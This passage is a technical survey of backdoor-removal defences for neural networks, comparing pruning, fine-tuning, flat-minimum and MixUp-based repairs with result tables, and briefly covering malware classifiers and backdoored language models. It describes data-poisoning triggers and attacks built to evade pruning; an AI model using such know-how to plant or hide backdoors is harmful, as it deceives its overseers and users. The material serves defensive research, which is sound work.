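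More clean data can worsen RNP's results. When Li and colleagues raised the clean set from 500 to 5,000 images, ASR fell further for most attacks, but accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to less than 30% for the Input-Aware attack and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. Li's group suspects that a larger clean set leads RNP to remove neurons that normal classification needs. They also report that RNP works poorly when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and that it lowers accuracy too much on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet.

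### Ranking neurons by how far they move

TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense) also begins with unlearning on clean images. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared it with unlearning on triggered images and found that largely the same neurons changed most in both. They therefore rank each neuron by

sum over its weights of |weight after unlearning − weight before|

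and suspect those at the top. This seems to contradict RNP, which assumes that unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons mostly intact. The two can fit together, because weights can change a lot without the backdoor getting weaker. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning increases the neurons' activation on triggered images, and a stronger backdoor would also explain why Li and colleagues' unlearned models favour the target class.

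The method then returns to the original model, takes the top 15% of neurons, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. Sparing the other weights helps because the suspected neurons also contribute to normal classification. When Lin and colleagues instead zeroed whole neurons until the attack success rate was roughly zero, accuracy fell to between 70% and 76% for four attacks. Zeroing only the most-changed weights kept accuracy between 81% and 83%.

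Fine-tuning on clean data recovers the rest, but it can also revive the backdoor. After plain fine-tuning, ASR rose from zero to between 1.69% and 7.6%. TSBD therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ · (size of the loss's gradient)

Lin and colleagues chose the penalty because backdoored networks have larger gradients than clean ones. With the penalty, the attack success rate rose only to between 1.37% and 2.64%, and accuracy recovered just as well.

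With 2,500 clean images, TSBD cut the average ASR of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18%, while accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by two to three and a half points for the attacks with the clearest comparison, such as BadNets (56.23% to 53.72%). The method's weakness is its reliance on the second stage. Removing the suspected weights in the first stage lowered accuracy by about ten points, so a defender needs enough clean data to restore it. The default tests also used backdoors planted by poisoning 10% of the training data, which may leave clearer traces than poisoning a smaller share.

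### The same methods side by side

Lin and colleagues also ran the older pruning methods on the same networks with the same 2,500 clean images. The table gives the ASR after each repair, and the averages cover all eight attacks. "Stripes" is a clean-label attack with a faint striped trigger.

| Attack | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48% | 57.13% | 5.91% | 24.97% | 1.31% |
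| Blended | 96.11% | 99.26% | 84.90% | 79.74% | 2.61% |
| Input-Aware | 1.72% | 0.04% | 1.32% | 1.84% | 1.94% |
| WaNet | 17.10% | 1.09% | 2.22% | 0.96% | 0.88% |
| Stripes | 2.37% | 26.20% | 36.43% | 98.27% | 1.27% |
| Average ASR | 34.75% | 54.67% | 36.53% | 29.28% | 2.18% |
| Average clean accuracy | 92.13% | 91.84% | 91.02% | 88.99% | 91.70% |

WaNet and the Input-Aware attack, which Neural Cleanse could rarely identify, were among the easiest to prune away. Pruning doesn't need to represent the trigger, so a warp is no harder to remove than a patch. By contrast, Neural Cleanse found the blended trigger's target class every time in Xu and colleagues' test, but three of the four pruning methods here barely weakened that trigger.

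The older methods do far worse in this table than in their own papers. ANP left an ASR of 84.90% for the blended trigger here, but 0.46% in Wu and Wang's test and 0.50% in Li and colleagues'. The networks, the share of poisoned data and the tuning all differ. Li and colleagues adjusted ANP's settings for each attack, while Lin and colleagues used the settings that BackdoorBench recommends. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune for it, so the weaker results are probably closer to what an owner should expect. RNP may still be better than its results here. Its ASR and accuracy for the striped trigger are identical to those of the unrepaired network, which suggests that this run pruned nothing. On Tiny ImageNet it pruned too much and lowered one network's accuracy from 57.45% to 15.57%.

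TSBD's developers ran the comparison, so the usual caveat applies to its lead. It is more surprising that plain fine-tuning, which removes no neurons, left a slightly lower average attack success rate than ANP and a much lower one than Fine-Pruning.

### Backdoors that share neurons with normal features

All of these methods rely on a difference between backdoor neurons and ordinary ones, and an attacker can reduce it. One attack in Li and colleagues' tests shapes the poisoned images so that their features collide with those of clean images. ANP left this attack's ASR at 74.75% and lowered accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%, while RNP left ASR at 1.80% and accuracy at 90.93%. Li and colleagues then built an attack against RNP by finding the neurons it would prune, perturbing them, and fine-tuning the model on clean data. This attack's ASR was only 73.36% before repair, but it was still 18.09%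 after RNP and 54.01% after ANP.

Clean-label attacks may produce this overlap without any special effort. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies one in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons of one layer, with accuracy allowed to fall by up to four points, left ASR unchanged in three of the test settings. The largest reduction was 28 percentage points, with an uncertainty nearly as large. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for the target class, which leaves no dormant backdoor neurons to prune. However, the test omitted Fine-Pruning's fine-tuning step, which is meant to handle such overlap. In Wu and Wang's tests, ANP reduced the ASR of two clean-label backdoors to 0.28% and 3.98%, so clean labels alone don't make a backdoor impossible to prune.

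### Outside image classification

Malware classifiers decide whether a program is harmless or malicious. An attacker can plant a backdoor in one by adding a trigger to harmless programs and submitting them to a public collection, without changing any labels. Malware with the same trigger then passes as harmless.

PBP uses shifts in activations to repair such classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a backdoored and a clean classifier and examined the 20% of neurons in each layer with the highest backdoor sensitivity. Adding the trigger to malware barely changed these neurons' activations in the clean classifier but changed them substantially in the backdoored one, where the change grew from layer to layer.

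PBP finds such neurons without the trigger by training a "noise model" on clean data and using it to mark neurons whose activations look abnormal. It then fine-tunes the classifier on clean data but reverses the sign of the gradient for the marked neurons. Unlike pruning, this keeps the neurons in the network. Nguyen and colleagues report that PBP cut ASR from 100% to almost 0% with 1% of the training data. They tested it on Windows and Android programs, against one attack that hides any malware and another that protects a single malware family. A low ASR means more here than it does for images because there are only two classes, so any malware that isn't classified as harmless is classified correctly.

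*TimeGuard* adapts Fine-Pruning to forecasting models, which predict numbers rather than classes, by pruning until the forecasting error has risen by a set amount.

Pruning has been less successful for text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of choosing what to prune in language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the best strategy, a backdoor called HiddenKiller, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, still flipped 31.71% of the labels. For a backdoor triggered by writing style, the lowest rate was 28.11%. Accuracy stayed above 91% in both cases.

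## Fine-tuning on clean data without a trigger

A defender can also try to repair the model just by fine-tuning it on the clean set, without synthesising a trigger or searching for suspicious neurons. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this stopped the BadNets trigger but left the blended trigger working almost every time. Several groups have tried to explain such failures and to change the fine-tuning so that it removes the backdoor.

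### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is low before fine-tuning starts. The gradient, which determines how far a training step moves each weight, is then small too. The clean set contains no triggered images, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the backdoor still works.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, a different paper from the one on BI-BAU, measured how little the weights move. They took a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, for which the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy went from 93.44% to 92.48%. In the last convolutional layer, the weight norms of the 512 neurons barely changed. (A neuron's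 weight norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.)

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's activation changed when they added the trigger to an image, to find which neurons served the backdoor. For all ten attacks they tested, the neurons that reacted most to the trigger tended to have the largest weight norms. They suggest that these neurons' large weights let the trigger's features override the normal ones. During plain fine-tuning, the gradients of these neurons were about as small as those of the other neurons, so training had no particular effect on the backdoor.

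More clean data helped only a little. With the same blended trigger, ASR after fine-tuning was 87.98% with 500 images, 82.22% with 2,500 and 77.20% with 5,000.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, ruled out a shortage of data more directly by fine-tuning on all the clean images they had. They then examined the networks on a straight line through the weights before and after fine-tuning:

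θ(t) = θ_start + t · (θ_tuned − θ_start)

At t = 0 this is the backdoored network, at t = 1 the fine-tuned one, and at t = 2 a network that has moved twice as far in the same direction. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the loss on clean images fell, but the backdoor kept working for every attack except BadNets, three of the four. Slightly beyond t = 1, ASR dropped sharply while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

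### The effect of the poisoning rate

How well plain fine-tuning works may also depend on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the last layer, on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. For most attacks, both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, where linear probing brought every attack success rate below 5%. Both usually failed at poisoning rates of 5% and below.

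They explain this by looking at the features that reach the last layer. In plots of these features for the blended trigger, the triggered images formed a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%. A new last layer can assign such a cluster to other classes. At 1%, the triggered images lay among the clean images of the target class, so the last layer could not separate them. Fine-tuning the whole network didn't shift the features far enough to change this.

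The finding for high poisoning rates conflicts with the 82.22% that Zhu and colleagues report at 10%, and with the result of Lin and colleagues. But Karim and colleagues, in their Fisher Information paper, report that after plain fine-tuning, also at 10%, the network correctly classified 81.38% of images with a blended trigger, so the ASR was at most 18.62%. All four groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, so the outcome probably depends on details such as the learning rate and the strength of the blend. A single figure for plain fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable baseline for judging a new method.

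### FT-SAM: perturbing the weights before each step

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each update has two steps. The first finds a small change ε to the weights w that raises the loss on a batch of clean images as much as possible:

ε = ρ · T²g / ‖Tg‖

Here g is the gradient at the current weights, T is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute value of each weight, and ρ sets the size of the change. The second step computes the gradient at the changed weights but applies it to the original ones:

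new w = w − η · (gradient of the loss at w + ε)

where η is the learning rate.

The matrix T directs most of the change to large weights. Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 0.5, with a gradient of 1 for each, and ρ is 0.5. Then T²g is (4, 0.25), the length of Tg is about 2.06, and ε is about (0.97, 0.06). The first weight is four times as large as the second, but its change is sixteen times as large.

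FT-SAM computes the gradient at perturbed weights, where the network fits the clean images less well, so the gradient is larger. In the networks Zhu and colleagues tested, the gradients were much larger than in plain fine-tuning, and largest for the neurons that reacted most to the trigger. The weight norms of those neurons also shrank the most during the repair. Unlike ANP, which uses a similar perturbation to choose neurons for pruning, FT-SAM keeps all the neurons and retrains them.

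Using 2,500 clean images, FT-SAM cut the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% of the training data, from 95.71% to 2.47%. Plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.81%. FT-SAM also raised average clean accuracy from 91.24% to 92.10%, mainly by restoring the networks hit by the two clean-label attacks, which had started at about 84.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR of eight attacks to 1.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%, compared with 55.75% after plain fine-tuning.

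FT-SAM can also replace the fine-tuning step in other repairs. Against the blended trigger, ANP followed by plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 42.28%, while ANP followed by FT-SAM left 2.57%. Against another attack, which used a smooth, low-frequency trigger, plain fine-tuning after ANP raised ASR from 26.38% to 63.33%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 4.00%.

FT-SAM looks weaker at low poisoning rates. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version because the original code was not yet public. For BadNets, it left an ASR of 2.99% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 23.72% at 1% and 43.04% at 0.5%. The trend is less regular for other attacks. For the blended trigger, ASR was 40.80% at 5% but 14.59% at 1%. Because the version tested was simplified, these figures may understate how well FT-SAM works, although Min and colleagues raised ρ from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10 after finding the original value too weak.

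### Feature Shift Tuning: changing the last layer

Min and colleagues first tried two simple ways to force the features to change. Both start by giving the last layer new random weights. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the last layer and trains everything before it, so that the features have to adapt to the new weights.

Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, average ASR was 74.36% after plain fine-tuning, 52.60% after FT-init and 15.11% after FE-tuning. However, freezing a randomly initialized layer reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 94.68% before the repair to 91.81% after FE-tuning, compared with 93.64% after FT-init.

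Feature Shift Tuning (FST) is meant to get both benefits. It also starts with a random last layer and trains the whole network, but it minimises

(loss on clean images) + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where w holds the weights of the new last layer and w_old those of the compromised one. The term ⟨w, w_old⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same place and adds up the results. If the old weights are (3, 4), the inner product is 25 for the same weights, 0 for (4, −3), which is at right angles to them, and −25 for (−3, −4), which points the opposite way.

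Without the condition on the length of w, training could reduce this term by making the weights larger. For example, the weights (−30, −40) would give −250. FST therefore rescales w to its original length after every step. As the last layer turns away from its original direction, the earlier layers have to produce different features to keep the clean loss low. Min and colleagues use the last layer as a stand-in for the features because the defender has no triggered images and can't measure the backdoor's features directly.

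FST took ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate (0.3% to 5%), it reduced average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. The table shows the ASR that remained after each form of fine-tuning when the attacker had poisoned only 0.5% of the data. NGF is an earlier method by Karim's group that also looks for flat minima.

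| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | Simplified FT-SAM | NGF | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.07% | 43.04% | 10.16% | 79.32% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 75.99% | 29.32% | 10.03% | 49.80% | 0.06% |
| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 99.96% | 84.37% | 51.96% | 96.16% | 1.71% |

FST also worked against an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features close together, cutting its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%. The attacker poisons only 0.3% of the data and adds some triggered images with correct labels, so that the network doesn't learn a separate cluster for triggered images.

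Larger networks lost more accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, with a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, ASR fell to 0.19%, but accuracy dropped from 85.22% to 79.67%. FT-init did almost as well, with an ASR of 1.90% and an accuracy of 80.38%, so replacing the last layer accounted for nearly all of the drop in ASR.

How well FST works also depends on the network's architecture. It failed on a VGG network whose classifier has several layers until Min and colleagues applied the penalty to all of those layers. Even then, the attack that keeps features close together retained an ASR of 45.44%.

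### FIP: penalising sharp minima

Karim and colleagues' Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP) is based on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Training ends near a minimum of the loss. Small changes to the weights raise the loss much more in a sharp minimum than in a flat one. Karim and colleagues argue that a backdoored network ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data.

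Karim and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. For a BadNets network on CIFAR-10, this was 573.8 before FIP and 2.79 after. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance moved, so a step of 0.01 in the steepest direction would raise the loss by about 0.029 before FIP and 0.00014 after. They also followed four attacks during training and found that sharpness grew as the network became good at both the clean and backdoor tasks.

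Computing this curvature at every step would take too long. FIP instead uses the Fisher information matrix F, which it can estimate from ordinary gradients. The sum of the diagonal of F, written Tr(F), is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It serves as an approximate upper limit on the largest curvature. FIP minimises

(loss on clean images) + η_F · Tr(F) + (η_r / 2) · Σ F̄ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

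The constants η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty flattens the minimum, and the second protects clean accuracy by keeping each weight θᵢ near its starting value θ̄ᵢ. The factor F̄ᵢ, which FIP computes once from the clean set, estimates how much each weight matters for clean images, so that less important weights can move more freely.

A faster version splits each weight matrix into directions and a list of strengths, known as singular values, and trains only the strengths. In one layer, this means training 256 numbers instead of 819,200. The repair took 20.8 seconds on average, about a fifth of the time for FT-SAM. Splitting the matrices of a ResNet-18 took another 3.63 seconds.

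Against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, FIP lowered ASR by 95.86 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 2.28 points. FT-SAM lowered ASR nearly as much, by 94.29 points, but lowered accuracy by 4.53 points. The hardest attack for FIP, which mixes features that already occur in clean images, still had an ASR of 14.60% after purification. On ImageNet, with 5% poisoning, FIP lowered average ASR by 95.44 points and accuracy by 2.40 points.

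With only ten clean images, one per class, FIP cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 7.38% with an accuracy of 83.82%, compared with 10.46% and 74.10% for FT-SAM. These tests all use poisoning rates of at least 5%, so they give little evidence about the low rates at which Min and colleagues found fine-tuning methods weakest. In Min and colleagues' tests, NGF, an earlier method from the group behind FIP, left an average ASR of 15.00% on CIFAR-10 and 45.39% on Tiny ImageNet.

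### D3: moving away from the starting weights

Wei and colleagues drew a simple conclusion from their straight-line experiment. If networks a little further from the start have a weaker backdoor, the defender should move as far as clean accuracy allows. Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), aims to

maximise the distance between θ and θ_start, with the clean loss at most ε

where ε is now a limit on the loss. In practice, D3 turns the limit into a penalty and minimises

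−(distance of the selected weights from their starting values) + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε)

While the clean loss stays below ε, the penalty is zero and training only increases the distance. Above ε, the penalty grows, and λ determines how strongly it pushes training to restore accuracy.

D3 measures the distance only on selected weights, usually in one or a few layers, because moving all the weights far from their starting values could make the network overfit the small clean set. D3 also keeps the size of the selected weights fixed. Otherwise, multiplying a whole layer by ten would count as a large distance but leave the predictions nearly unchanged.

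This makes D3 a close relative of FST. If the old and new weights of a layer both have length C, then

‖w − w_old‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_old⟩

so lowering FST's inner product is the same as increasing the ordinary distance between the two layers. The methods still differ in how they treat clean images. FST keeps lowering the clean loss throughout, and D3 stops once the loss is below the limit. D3 also has no need to start from a random layer. Wei and colleagues compared it with eight other repairs on seven attacks and report that it matched them and often did better.

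*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) applies a similar idea to suspected neurons. It gives these neurons new random weights, then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the cosine similarity between the neurons' new and old weights. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on direction.

### Neural Attention Distillation: learning from a fine-tuned copy

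*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender first fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The other copy, the student, then learns to classify the same images while matching the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, the student should learn the weaker response too.

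Li and colleagues report that this method removes backdoors far more effectively than standard fine-tuning or pruning. In Zhu and colleagues' later test on CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller, with an average ASR of 23.69% compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. The method helped a lot against the Input-Aware attack, where ASR was 10.43% instead of 65.85%, but ASR was still 55.04% for the blended trigger and 75.47% for the low-frequency trigger. Plain fine-tuning fails badly on both triggers, so the student was probably copying a teacher that still had the backdoor.

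Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that the method left a noticeable ASR and lowered accuracy. Their version makes the student match the relations between attention maps as well as the maps themselves. They report that it reduced ASR by up to 94.85% relative to the original method, the best case among six attacks. It still relies on a good teacher.

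### How well the explanations hold up

These methods share the idea that ordinary training leaves the network too close to its backdoored state. They differ in how they define "too close", and the experiments support some definitions better than others.

The evidence for the role of sharpness is mostly correlational. Backdoored networks have sharp minima and repaired ones have flat minima, even when the repair method doesn't aim for flatness. After ANP, for example, the largest curvature of the BadNets network was 8.42, not far from the 2.79 after FIP. Flatness could therefore be a result of removing the backdoor rather than the cause. Karim and colleagues' theory doesn't settle this, because it compares upper bounds on the sharpness of clean and backdoored networks, and a network with a higher bound isn't necessarily sharper.

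Removing the sharpness penalty from FIP tests this more directly. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning without the penalty reduced ASR from nearly 100% to between 2.66% and 6.38%. Adding the penalty reduced it further, to between 0.12% and 2.64%. So the penalty helps, but most of the reduction came from fine-tuning the singular values while protecting the important weights.

Karim and colleagues also trained backdoored networks with a sharpness penalty, as an attacker who knew about FIP might do. The strongest penalty made the backdoor harder to plant, lowering its ASR from 100% to 76.04%. This fits their account, but it also shows that a backdoor can survive when training strongly favours a flat minimum. FIP then reduced the ASR to 6.95%, compared with 1.86% for the ordinary attack.

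Distance from the starting weights has somewhat better support. In the straight-line experiment, Wei and colleagues varied only how far the network moved. FST provides another test because Min and colleagues could vary α alone. As α rose from 0 to 0.1, ASR quickly fell below 5% for BadNets and the blended trigger.

But distance alone can't explain why backdoors are removed; which weights move, and in what direction, seems to matter more. Wei and colleagues reason that the starting weights are a minimum of the loss on triggered images with the target label, so moving away should raise that loss and weaken the backdoor. By the same argument, moving away should also raise the loss on clean images, since training fitted those too. The argument also doesn't rule out directions in which the loss stays flat, and the weights could move far in one of these without removing the backdoor. FIP removes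 backdoors while holding the weights near their starting values. When Karim and colleagues dropped that restriction, ASR changed by less than half a percentage point for each of the eight attacks, while clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on average.

Of the three accounts, only Min and colleagues' account of mixed features explains why fine-tuning has difficulty at low poisoning rates. It rests largely on two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between features. The FE-tuning results are stronger evidence, since forcing the features to change lowered ASR far more than plain fine-tuning did on the same networks.

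FT-SAM also lowers clean accuracy when the poisoning rate is high. In Karim and colleagues' tests at a 50% poisoning rate, it cut the ASR of the blended trigger to 2.97%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.28% to 65.70%. FIP left an ASR of 2.21% and an accuracy of 76.37%.

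## Replacing trigger synthesis with data augmentation

A defender needs the attacker's trigger to compute Karim and colleagues' ideal purification loss, and searching for a substitute trigger adds a lot of computation. Karim and colleagues replace the search with MixUp, a standard data augmentation technique that blends pairs of images. Their method, Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), trains one mask per neuron on the blended images and leaves the weights fixed.

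### Blending images and labels

*mixup* (2017) introduced the technique for ordinary training, as a simple change that adds very little computation. It blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With λ = 0.7, blending an image of a 7 with an image of a 4 gives a strong 7 and a faint 4, and the label is 70% "7" and 30% "4". The MixUp loss is the average loss on these blends, over all pairs in the clean set and all values of λ. A clean set of 500 images has 250,000 pairs, so the same blend rarely appears twice in training.

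When MixUp blends two training images, the second image can resemble a blended trigger. In a backdoored network, the faint trigger determines the label, whereas MixUp trains the network to give a faint image only a small share of the label. A trigger that is a small opaque patch resembles the second image much less.

Karim and colleagues also tried replacing MixUp with other augmentations on CIFAR-10. RandAug applies randomly chosen distortions, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, AugMix blends several distorted versions of one image, and Cutout blanks out a square. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair, and its last column gives clean accuracy for the network with the blended trigger.

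| Augmentation | ASR, BadNets | ASR, stripes | ASR, blended | Clean accuracy, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.11% |
| RandAug | 35.35% | 4.83% | 58.48% | 80.72% |
| CutMix | 7.42% | 6.31% | 99.58% | 92.55% |
| AugMix | 6.13% | 5.17% | 100% | 92.66% |
| Cutout | 5.33% | 5.34% | 100% | 92.68% |
| Adversarial examples | 5.89% | 4.15% | 8.56% | 78.97% |
| MixUp | 1.74% | 0.12% | 0.31% | 93.17% |

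Only MixUp removed the blended trigger without a large loss of accuracy, so a strong augmentation is evidently not enough by itself. Of these three triggers, the choice of augmentation mattered most for the blended one. The striped trigger also covers the whole picture, but every augmentation cut its ASR to 6.31% or less.

### Soft masks with a lower limit

Training millions of weights on a few hundred images can make a network overfit those images. NFT therefore trains only the neuron masks, which start at 1 and scale each neuron's incoming weights. ANP and RNP also learn neuron masks, but they use them to decide which neurons to prune. NFT keeps the masks at their final values, so a suspicious neuron can stay in the network at reduced strength, such as 40%.

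Each mask has a lower limit that falls with depth:

μ(l) = α · e^(−βl)

where l is the number of the layer. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.29 in layer 2, 0.07 in layer 5 and 0.005 in layer 10. After every training step, NFT moves any mask outside the range from μ(l) to 1 back to the nearest end of it. It does not mask the first layer at all, because that layer mostly detects general features. In the deep layers the limit is so low that a mask can practically switch a neuron off.

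Karim and colleagues chose this shape because they believe a backdoor affects the deeper layers more. That may not hold for every trigger, since Wu and Wang suspected the early layers in their digit network. The limit also has a fairly small effect, as removing it raised ASR by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points in tests with three attacks.

The values of α and β also matter somewhat. On LIRA, an attack that learns a nearly invisible trigger, nine pairs of values left ASRs between 1.53% and 5.23%. The main comparison reports the lowest figure. An owner who doesn't know the trigger could not measure ASRs to find the best pair, but choosing the worst of the nine would have raised the ASR by only 3.7 percentage points.

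Finally, a penalty keeps the masks near 1, so that the repaired network stays close to the original. The full objective is

min over m, with μ(l) ≤ m ≤ 1, of [ MixUp loss of the masked network + η · Σ (1 − m) ]

The constant η is 0.0005 divided by the number of clean images per class. Suppose a network has 4,810 neurons, like the ResNet-18 in Wu and Wang's tests, and every mask falls to 0.5. The penalty is then 1.2 with one image per class, but 0.024 with 50. AWM also penalises its masks, but its penalty pushes them towards 0 rather than 1.

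The penalty mainly protects clean accuracy. Without it, accuracy was 3.8 to 8.1 points lower with one image per class, and ASR barely changed. The benefit was about as large with ten images per class, although Karim and colleagues expect overfitting to matter less as the clean set grows.

### The theorem behind MixUp

Karim and colleagues support the use of MixUp with a theorem stating that the MixUp loss is an upper bound on the ideal purification loss if the trigger is small enough. Under that condition, a network with a low MixUp loss must also have a low loss on triggered images with their true labels, even though the defender has never seen the trigger.

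The theorem has four main conditions:

- The task has two classes, and the network is fully connected. Karim and colleagues say that similar conclusions hold for the usual loss with more classes, but they don't prove it.
- Around each image x, the network's output is linear, and it equals the product of the gradient and x. Networks with common activation functions such as ReLU satisfy this almost everywhere, as long as their neurons have no added constants.
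- A second-order approximation, which uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the clean image, replaces the exact loss.
- The length of the trigger, ‖δ‖, is at most ε, where

ε = R · c_x · (average of 1 − λ) · √d

In this formula, d is the number of values in an image. R is the smallest cosine, over all clean images, between an image and the gradient of the network's output with respect to that image. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. c_x sets a minimum brightness for the images, because every image must have a length of at least c_x · √d.

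Some assumed values show how restrictive the last condition is. A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. Let R be 0.1, c_x be 0.5 and the average of 1 − λ be 0.5. Then

ε = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 1.4

A 3 × 3 patch changes 27 values. If each changes by 1, the full range, the patch's length is √27, or about 5.2, almost four times the limit. A blended trigger at 20% strength also exceeds the limit. If the noise typically differs from the image by 0.4, the trigger's length is 0.2 × 0.4 × 55.4, or about 4.4.

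The theorem would cover the patch only if the cosine were at least 0.375 for every clean image. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.1 may be an overestimate.

The linearity condition is also a problem, because a trigger can activate neurons that are dormant on the clean image, and the gradient at that image does not reflect them. An approximation around the clean image can therefore miss the backdoor entirely. The proof also assumes that the network responds no more strongly to the trigger than to the image, but a backdoored network responds more strongly to the trigger. Karim and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the goal of the ideal loss is a network that ignores the trigger, but the repair has not yet produced such a network.

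Even where the bound holds, it is loose. A blended label is never certain, so the MixUp loss can't fall to zero. With two equally common classes and all values of λ equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so a bound of 0.25 would still allow the network to misclassify up to 36% of triggered images.

The proof builds on *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), which derives a similar bound for adversarial perturbations but claims robustness only against small attacks and leaves larger ones to future research. The theorem therefore doesn't cover NFT's success against patches and blends, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

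### Results from 2024

Karim and colleagues tested NFT on CIFAR-10 against 14 attacks that poisoned 10% of the training data, giving it 500 clean images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they tested it against 11 attacks and gave it 3% of the training data, about 38,000 images. They ran the rival methods themselves. The table gives the average drops in ASR and clean accuracy, in percentage points, and the average running time on CIFAR-10 with an Nvidia RTX 3090.

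| Method | CIFAR-10, fall in ASR | CIFAR-10, fall in accuracy | ImageNet, fall in ASR | ImageNet, fall in accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 92.63 | 5.94 | 90.08 | 5.17 | 118.1 s |
| I-BAU | 88.10 | 4.66 | 88.90 | 7.41 | 92.5 s |
| AWM | 91.21 | 3.71 | 90.01 | 4.72 | 112.5 s |
| FT-SAM | 92.61 | 4.26 | 92.24 | 5.61 | 98.7 s |
| RNP | 92.06 | 2.95 | 89.37 | 3.66 | 102.6 s |
| NFT | 95.56 | 1.81 | 94.03 | 2.84 | 28.4 s |

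NFT had the best result in every column. It also lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor only from 95.21% to 94.10%. However, the running times depend partly on the settings. ANP ran for 500 epochs and NFT for 100, while I-BAU ran for ten epochs on five times as many clean images.

The backdoors in these tests seem to have been unusually easy to remove. Plain fine-tuning on 500 images left an ASR of only 4.81% for the blended trigger, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 87.98% with the same number of images. Across the nine attacks for which Karim and colleagues report plain fine-tuning, the average ASR was about 6.0% after fine-tuning and 2.7% after NFT. NFT's lower ASR on these networks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would remove a backdoor that is harder to remove.

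MixUp also contributes less than the theorem might suggest. With 100 clean images, training the masks without MixUp reduced ASR from nearly 100% to between 7.81% and 10.59% for three attacks (Input-Aware, WaNet and LIRA). Adding MixUp reduced it further, to between 1.72% and 2.96%, so the masks accounted for most of the reduction. Cutout and AugMix failed on the blended trigger, which suggests that MixUp matters much more there, although oddly both did worse than plain fine-tuning.

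MixUp can help other repair methods, but the benefit is less clear-cut. When Karim and colleagues added strong augmentation to RNP, the attack success rate fell by 2 to 6 points for each of four attacks, but clean accuracy also fell, by as much as 6 points.

### One clean image per class

In the hardest test on CIFAR-10, the defender had ten images, one per class. The ranges below cover the Input-Aware attack, WaNet and LIRA.

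| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 83.01% to 91.45% | 55.73% to 66.64% |
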